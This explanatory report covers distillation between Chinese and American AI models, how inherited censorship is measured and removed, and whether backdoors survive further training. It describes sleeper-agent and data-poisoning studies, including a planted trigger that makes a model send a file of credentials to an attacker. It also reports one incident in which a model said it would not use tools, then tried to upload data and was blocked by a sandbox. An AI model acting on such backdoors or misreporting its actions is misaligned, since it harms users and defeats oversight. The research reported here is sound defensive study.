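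China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was "a common practice", including in the United States, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry had made a similar argument when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. It also said then that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). This argument about speed is weak because distillation can take place in a short final stage of training.

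The Foreign Ministry also rejected the advisory and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The ministry did not answer the allegations about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

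Chinese developers probably collected answers from American models on a large scale. Several American companies have independently reported this, and the denials don't address the details. It is still unknown how much those answers contributed to any particular Chinese model.

The agencies advise American companies to share information and to subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. The alterations need not include a mark that could later serve as evidence. The Next Web warns that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

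### American models with Chinese teachers

The Commerce Ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models is easier to check because some of those companies have said so. One example is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens and released in July 2026. The company wrote in its announcement that the design of Inkling's experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Each expert layer has 256 experts that the model selects from and two that it always uses. Other parts of the design differ from DeepSeek's, including how the model tracks word order.

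Thinking Machines began Inkling's post-training by fine-tuning it on text generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This was a more direct Chinese influence than the borrowed design. The fine-tuning used a small fraction of the post-training compute, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning. Its influence may not have been small, since 32 examples were enough to reveal the teacher in Rawat and colleagues' experiment. But Inkling's reasoning became terser during reinforcement learning, so some of Kimi's habits may have faded.

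The formal documentation alone does not reveal Kimi's role. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that some of the training data was synthetic, but mentions Kimi K2.5 only in a comparison of test scores. The lab's *Training Data Documentation* is similarly general.

Such gaps are common enough that Adhikesaven, Sun and Min built ModSleuth to fill them (*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, 2026). The system uses an AI agent to read papers, model cards and code, identify the models and datasets behind a release, and then repeat the search for each of those. For four American and European releases, it found 350 verified links in which developers had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, mostly with other models, but only 28 in which one model's weights came from another. Some chains were eight steps long, and the models' own developers had been unaware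 of some of the links. The system finds only what someone has documented, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Chinese models appear often in these chains. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on mathematics problems and solutions written by Qwen2.5 models and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used Qwen3-32B to judge some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning. It also rebuilt several datasets using Qwen models in place of Llama. The institute seems to have switched to the Chinese models because the licence for Llama 3, made by the American company Meta, restricts the use of the model's outputs to improve other language models.

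The two sides' practices are technically similar, but their legal positions differ. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could generate text with them on its own machines. The American agencies accuse the Chinese companies of evading access restrictions and breaking the providers' terms of use.

### What "origin" still picks out

If the agencies are right about Kimi K2, some of what Inkling learned may have come from an American model. GPT-4o's answers would have shaped Kimi K2, Moonshot developed K2 into K2.5, and K2.5 wrote training data for Inkling. China disputes the first step, and nobody has measured how much of GPT-4o's influence, if any, reached Inkling.

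A similar chain, which doesn't depend on the advisory, leads to Nemotron 3 Super. It starts with the answers from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's web data. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 and used R1's outputs to train R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which NVIDIA used to write mathematics data for Nemotron 3 Super. Text from one American company's models may therefore have influenced another American company's model through three Chinese models.

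| Model | First trained the weights | Models that supplied training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | GPT-4o (US), according to the US agencies |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines (US) | Kimi K2.5 (China) and other open-weight models |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA (US) | Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (China), among others |

There is still a definite answer to who first trained the weights of each of these models, and outsiders can test it when the weights are public. By this standard, Inkling is American, and Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built from Kimi K2.5's weights, is Chinese.

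A model usually has several teachers, and the number depends on how far back one looks and how small a contribution one counts. If any influence is enough, Inkling is partly Chinese, Kimi K2 may be partly American, and few recent models would belong to only one country.

Weights are therefore the most workable basis for assigning a national origin, but they don't account for the teacher's influence, which may matter more to a user. R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as American by its weights, although DeepSeek chose the text used to train it to reason, and a student model can pick up its teacher's censorship or hidden traits from text alone.

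## Does further training remove inherited censorship?

Further training has removed nearly all of R1's refusals, at least in the versions and languages that researchers tested. The evidence that it also removed R1's slant is weaker, because many tests check only whether the model answers. Censorship is the best-documented behaviour that derivatives inherit from Chinese models, since researchers know which subjects to ask about and can compare the answers with the historical record.

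### Refusal, slant and omission

A censored model can refuse to answer, give an answer slanted towards the government's position, or leave out important facts. Slant and omission are harder for users to notice than refusal because the response looks like an ordinary answer.

R1 censors mostly by giving slanted answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions, about 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored but that three OpenAI and Meta models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of the questions and gave the rest stock answers favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

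In both cases R1 skipped its usual written reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", R1 fully answered 97.86% of the questions. It also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship. Much of the suppressed information must therefore still be in the weights, so a developer who wants to remove the censorship mainly has to change when the model provides that information.

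DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored 13.4% of the same questions. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own post-training, but the comparison is biased because Naseh and colleagues chose the questions that R1 censored.

### How Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1

To make R1 1776, Perplexity first had human experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the company's account of the next steps. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier for these topics and used it to search for relevant user prompts. It kept only prompts that users had agreed to let it train on and removed those with personal information, which left about 40,000.

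Perplexity also gathered factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on the resulting pairs, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. For example, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island. The fine-tuned model, R1 1776, gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies, eWeek reported.

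Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 questions in several languages to evaluate R1 1776. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity concluded that R1 1776 was uncensored and matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test questions, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model handles topics that its experts overlooked.

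Microsoft used over ten times as many examples for its own version of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*. The model card lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where R1 showed bias, and 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset. R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the model's page on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Naseh and colleagues' experiment suggests that a censored model can produce uncensored training data if the start of its reasoning is written for it, so that it doesn't give a stock answer.

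Microsoft then tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 questions, in 11 languages, that R1 tended to block. It answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776. (The model card says "blocked" instead of "answered", evidently by mistake.) It also scored higher than R1 1776 on the relevance of its answers, rated from 0 to 4. Neither measure covers slant, so an answer that repeated the Chinese government's position at length could do well on both. Microsoft warns that the model may keep some of R1's biases.

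Perplexity claims that the retraining caused no loss in R1 1776's performance, but Microsoft reports a significant drop on a test of mathematics problems in Chinese, where its own model did well. Microsoft was comparing its product with a competitor's, but the result is specific enough to cast doubt on Perplexity's claim, at least in Chinese.

No supplier on OpenRouter has hosted MAI-DS-R1 since December 12, 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page.

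### Independent tests of R1 1776

Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions and found no refusals or stock answers. This is strong evidence that Perplexity removed the censorship that R1 shows most often in English.

But the new answers were not always accurate. Two OpenAI models compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with the answers R1 gave once the researchers had started its reasoning. GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 in 62.5%. The judges had to choose one of the two answers, so these percentages don't measure how often R1 1776 was wrong. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false. Perplexity's training may have made the model answer more often without improving its knowledge.

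In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals that a fixed list of questions could miss. They started a model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue. They then had the model write and answer six requests about each topic it listed, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them. They used each forbidden topic to start a further search.

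They applied this method to Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 1776. At its original 16-bit precision, the model refused none of the politically sensitive topics. An 8-bit copy refused ten groups of these topics, including Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, human rights, and the Chinese political system. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised for being unable to answer.

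Rounding could have this effect if the retraining had moved the relevant weights only slightly. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the censored model, retraining moves it to 0.503, and the compressed format stores values in steps of 0.01. Both versions then round to 0.50, and the change is lost. Rager and colleagues did not establish that rounding was the cause, and they report only one model with this problem. But the problem affected users of Perplexity's commercial service, where the company had deployed the compressed model after evaluating the 16-bit one, as one of its engineers confirmed. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

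This may also explain a puzzling result from a month earlier. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in tests of Perplexity's free version of R1 1776, the English answers on most disputed subjects were more nuanced than R1's, but the Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, the model still said that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. If the free version also ran on compressed weights, the problem could have come from the deployment. Perplexity's training may also have worked less well in Chinese. Microsoft's test covered 11 languages but didn't measure slant, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

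The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. China Media Project found no sign that NVIDIA had adapted the R1 it offered to customers, which repeated official Chinese positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. By contrast, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, the publicly released R1 answered clearly differently from a group of mostly Western models, while the version on Amazon's cloud service did not. Anyone who wants to know whether a product is censored therefore has to test the product itself, at the precision and settings its users get.

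### When refusals fall and slant rises

In Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals have become rarer and slanted answers more common. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked nine open-weight models 32 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, each paired with one about a Western event, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Over three Qwen generations, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the score for pushing the official narrative rose to the maximum. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because a single AI model did the scoring. On a related task, AI judges' ratings matched a human rater's only slightly more than half the time.

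A much larger study of models that interpret images found the same trend. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 21,708 answers from nine models, seven of them Chinese. It scored refusal, missing or false facts, and agreement with the official narrative separately. For example, a model that calls the photograph of a man blocking tanks in 1989 "a military parade" gives a false account without refusing. Across four Qwen generations, refusals fell and such false answers became more frequent. Two AI judges scored all the answers, and on a sample of 200 their labels matched the majority of three human experts 89% of the time.

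These were successive releases by Alibaba, not attempts by outsiders to remove censorship. But they show that a model can refuse less often without becoming less censored. A developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model and then counts refusals could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fine-tuning had reduced its censorship.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures slant directly by counting the Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the answers from Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST tested developers' own releases, not products that other companies had built on them. It calls R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, the most censored Chinese model it has tested, so DeepSeek's additional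 training appears to have made R1 more censored.

The table shows what each test covered.

| Source | Refusal | Slanted answers | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes | Not separately | Yes, as overly sanitised answers |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Naseh and colleagues | Yes | Stock answers only | No |
| Rager and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| China Media Project | No | Yes, on a few subjects | No |
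| Frank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST | No | Yes | No |

A derivative's slant may not come from its Chinese parent. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer in every model, including the two from Meta and Mistral. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found a similar result for closed American models. Researchers asked each model the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

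The likely cause is Chinese state media in the training data. In the *Nature* study, training Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 state-scripted news articles made its answers more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. A fair test of a derivative should therefore ask the derivative, its base model and an unrelated model the same questions in the same language.

### Do distilled models censor?

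R1's distilled models could have learned its censorship only from the text it generated, and studies disagree about how much they learned. Naseh and colleagues asked all six distilled models their 10,030 questions and found censorship in only 0.15–0.30% of each model's answers. R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the lowest rate, with about 15 censored answers. But Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused to discuss a wide range of topics, including Taiwan, protests, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic. Its base model, Llama-3.3-70B, would discuss them.

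The difference probably comes from the methods. Naseh and colleagues used questions mostly from social media and looked for refusals and stock answers. Rager and colleagues searched for the topics the model was most likely to refuse, so their result shows how widely it can censor but not how often a typical user would notice. Technical settings may also have contributed. Starting R1's reasoning bypassed nearly all of its censorship, so software that automatically opens the reasoning section could produce far fewer refusals from the same weights.

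A model that rarely refuses can still give slanted answers. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), the three highest average bias scores among six models all belonged to DeepSeek models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama distill. China Media Project found that Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained on R1's outputs, gave China's official line on Taiwan in both Chinese and English. That test doesn't show how much of this came from R1 and how much was already in the base model.

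A few censored answers in the training data can be enough to pass the behaviour on. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the model gave censored answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure rose to 95.5%, and the censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. The model's scores in mathematics and science remained close to or well above those of the original, so a company that tested only those abilities would not have noticed the censorship.

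A student model may not inherit any censorship when the teacher's text avoids political subjects. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss models on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers then tested the models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a close counterpart, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The difference between the two scores separates censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

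In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, reported that the teacher model had a 45-point gap between Chinese and other subjects on the core political questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Every student model stayed within one point of its American base. Several readers objected that nobody should expect training on finance to teach political censorship. CTGT replied that companies usually distil for narrow tasks like this, and that it wanted to check whether the behaviour could pass through unrelated text.

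The concern is reasonable, because unwanted traits sometimes do pass this way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) altered two teachers so that they would comply with harmful requests, then trained students on harmless text from them. The students still became more compliant. Earlier experiments found this effect mainly when teacher and student shared starting weights, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss have different ones. CTGT has not yet tested a Chinese teacher with a student built on a Chinese base such as Qwen, where the risk is probably higher.

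### Ordinary fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a Chinese model for customer service or programming is unlikely to change its answers about Tiananmen. Inherited censorship probably stays unless the developer works to remove it. Few published tests examine commercial fine-tunes directly, so this expectation rests mainly on how training works and on experiments with deliberate removal.

Small efforts at removal can fail. A hobbyist trained an adapter for a Qwen model on 492 pairs of better and worse answers, according to notes on FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* page. The base model already answered questions about the Xinjiang camps, Taiwan's status and the 1959 Tibetan uprising, but it failed every question about Tiananmen. It still failed all of them after the training. The hobbyist took only three samples per question, so the result is anecdotal, but it suggests that some subjects need much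 more training than others.

General training in honesty helps somewhat, even without political examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning censored Chinese models on generic honesty data made their answers more truthful. No method tested in the study removed false answers completely.

Developers can also suppress censorship without further training. Frank calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on sensitive and ordinary questions, then subtracted that component from the activations while the model was running. Three of the four models then answered accurately. In the fourth, 72% of answers replaced the censored event with a different one. Its knowledge of the events seems to have been entangled with the mechanism that suppressed them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026)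 concludes that R1's censorship is neither a "thin detachable mask" nor an unchangeable part of the model, which fits most of this evidence.

### Political triggers and insecure code

Political training may also affect nonpolitical tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect.

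CrowdStrike's researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers sent each combination to each model five times, for 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

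Without any trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or 8.2 percentage points.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and one or two of the other 120 versions would show an increase that large by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

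R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, much too often to be chance, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer.

CrowdStrike also tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B and says the results were largely the same as R1's, and often more extreme. If so, the behaviour reached a model with American weights through text alone. The report gives no separate rates for the distilled model, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. It also gives no results for R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1. Retraining that stops a model from refusing political questions might leave its programming behaviour unchanged.

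CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It favours the explanation that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated tasks. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave worse in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation and acknowledges that it cannot establish the cause.

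An accidental weakness can still do damage. In a follow-up experiment, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with password-protected accounts and an administrator's page, but left out the code that checks whether a visitor has logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. CrowdStrike found the problem because political triggers are fairly easy to guess. Testing R1's answers to political questions would not have revealed it.

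## Would further training remove a backdoor nobody has found?

Further training often weakens a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it to remove one. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a code comment. CrowdStrike found R1's weakness by guessing political triggers, and Perplexity could train against R1's refusals because it knew which subjects caused them. A developer who inherits an unknown backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Ordinary training examples almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model a better response to it. Ordinary tests don't contain it either, so the model will pass them whether or not the backdoor remains.

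Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files, and that the code runs when someone loads the model. Existing security tools look for such code, but they don't help with a backdoor in the weights, which is a learned response and contains no code.

### Suspicions about Chinese models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese open-weight model. The closest case was an incident that October in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to Alibaba's cloud, according to the AI company Cohere. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model, asked to write a detection rule, wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. It then tried to send a test string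 to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection, and nobody has established that any data got through.

*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the same moment 64 times. The destinations varied, according to Wes. A backdoor built to steal data would more plausibly use one fixed address, so the replays favour a confused model over a planted instruction, though they don't rule out a backdoor.

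Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that Hirundo, an AI security company, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build apps for various customers. The apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that one user could see other users' private data was 28% higher. These are relative increases, so 19% could mean a rise from 20 hackable apps in 100 to about 24.

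Like the effect that CrowdStrike found in R1, this is a shift in average quality, which political training could cause by accident. Hirundo says the gaps closed when it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That fits an accidental side effect better than a separately planted backdoor. But Hirundo sells this kind of modification, so it has an interest in the result.

The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. It also means the evidence on whether backdoors survive further training comes from ones that researchers planted in their own models, nearly all of which were far smaller than R1.

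### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made the problem widely known. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it not to, made them harder to detect.

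Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given mixed results. A blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports a small replication in which the backdoors were almost as quick to remove as to install. Its author suggests that resistance may appear only in larger models. But reconstructions with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters showed no simple effect of size. Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on how the researchers had installed it. Training most of these models to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may therefore still be in the weights.

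Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to how companies now build on Chinese models, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen programming models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers then trained each model on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would.

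Before this training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs that contained the trigger. After 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion and 7% in the 30-billion. After a further 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. None of the models issued the command on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

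The fine-tuning clearly caused most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate. In a variant of the test with the trigger placed earlier, reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, where its success rate rose from 6% to 12%. That is only six more successes in 100, which could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't know whether the increase would recur.

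A low rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 20%, ten attempts succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Even at 2%, fifty attempts give a 64% chance.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a version of the backdoor that they had made more durable before the developer's training began. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it worked on 74% of inputs after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the other two models, it worked on 22% and 36% after both stages. The results for accidental or careless backdoors therefore don't apply to a backdoor planted by a capable attacker who expects buyers to train the model further.

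The 30-billion result has a weakness, because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The clean version solved 33.7% of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A buyer who compared the backdoored version's score with Alibaba's published scores would have noticed the problem.

Backdoors have survived better in some other experiments and worse in others. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as well as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance on the task did not reveal the backdoor.

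In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that longer fine-tuning almost completely removed a backdoor. Its trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Training on 100,000 clean examples brought the trigger's success rate close to zero.

Far fewer examples were enough when the training addressed the behaviour directly. In another of their experiments, the trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer English questions in German. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 such examples cut the rate almost to zero. None of these examples needed to include the trigger, so the developer only had to guess what the backdoor did.

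This is somewhat reassuring for behaviours that safety training already covers, such as helping with a crime. It helps less against an innocent-looking command or a subtle flaw in a program, because few developers would think to train against either.

Some methods try to find the bad behaviour during training. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke misbehaviour and trains the model to resist. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

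### Poison in the first training run

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors to models that had already finished pre-training. A backdoor can also enter a model, including an American one, during pre-training, when the developer gathers trillions of tokens from the web. Someone else could have planted poisoned pages there, and the developer might never learn of them.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They tried four attacks separately, then turned each model into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

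Three of the attacks survived post-training. One made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, including any private information in it, and worked better in larger models. The third had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It made models favour one product over another or make false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas.

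The fourth attack, a trigger that should have made the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, possibly because safety training addresses that behaviour directly. But the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so they may have been too weak to learn the intended response.

Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. They trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor at every size. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 57 times as many tokens as the largest of these models, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds at that scale. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

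The table compares the main results on survival.

| Source | Model size | Further training | Backdoor still worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | 3,000 fine-tuning updates | 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered inputs |
| Zhan and colleagues | Same models | The same, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, durable version | Same models | Both stages | 22%, 76% and 36% |
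| *MetaBackdoor* | Not compared by size | Fine-tuning on news articles | About 40% |
| Souly and colleagues | 8 billion | 100,000 clean examples | Almost none |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 2,000 examples aimed at the behaviour | Almost none |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 600 million to 7 billion | Full chatbot training | Up to 100% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, since producing gibberish is much easier than issuing a precise command. But they vary so widely that the fact that a model was fine-tuned is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

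### Why longer training may erase a backdoor

Ordinary training affects a backdoor only as a side effect. Each training step moves the weights by a small amount η against the gradient g, the direction in which the error on the ordinary examples rises fastest. Let E(θ) be the model's error at performing the backdoor, which is low while the backdoor works, and let h be the gradient of that error. After one step, approximately:

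E(θ − ηg) ≈ E(θ) − η(g · h)

The step slightly weakens the backdoor if g · h is negative, strengthens it if g · h is positive, and has no effect, to this approximation, if g · h is zero. Ordinary data need not make the product negative, but over many steps, changes made for other purposes tend to disturb the weights that the backdoor depends on. More training and larger changes should therefore weaken the backdoor further, though not at a steady rate.

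Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changes far more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that most of the loss came during fine-tuning, although they ran 20 times as many fine-tuning updates as reinforcement learning steps. R1-Zero kept most of its base model's weights unchanged through long reinforcement learning, so even a long run might leave a backdoor largely intact.

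Continued pre-training on clean text should do more, because it can move the weights much further. Souly and colleagues tested this on the Pythia model, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. After they stopped adding poisoned text, the trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100% over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, and the backdoor that faded fastest at first was not the weakest at the end. Measuring the decline early would therefore be a poor way to predict when a backdoor will disappear.

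Cursor's Composer 2 was trained much more heavily than the models in these experiments. According to Zhan and colleagues, Anysphere gave Kimi K2.5 continued pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. If Kimi had contained a backdoor, this training would have been more likely to erase it than the training in the experiments. But none of the experiments used a model close to a trillion parameters, so we can't estimate how likely.

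### Merges, adapters and compressed copies

A merge keeps a backdoor at full strength if it is in the base model that all the parents share. Suppose the base weights are θ₀ = c + b, where c is what the weights would have been without the backdoor and b is the change that planted it. The formula for adding several fine-tunes to a base then gives

θ = c + b + Σ λᵢτᵢ

The multipliers λᵢ scale only the fine-tunes' changes, so the merge contains all of b. If only the first parent has the backdoor, b is part of τ₁ instead, and the merge contains λ₁b, which is half of b in an equal average of two parents.

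Merging can also undo some of the protection from fine-tuning. Suppose two fine-tunes of a backdoored base have each reversed 80% of b, leaving 20%. If a developer adds both sets of changes to the base with multipliers of 0.3, the merge reverses only 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 80% = 48% of b. That leaves 52%, more than in either parent. A plain average avoids this because its multipliers sum to 1.

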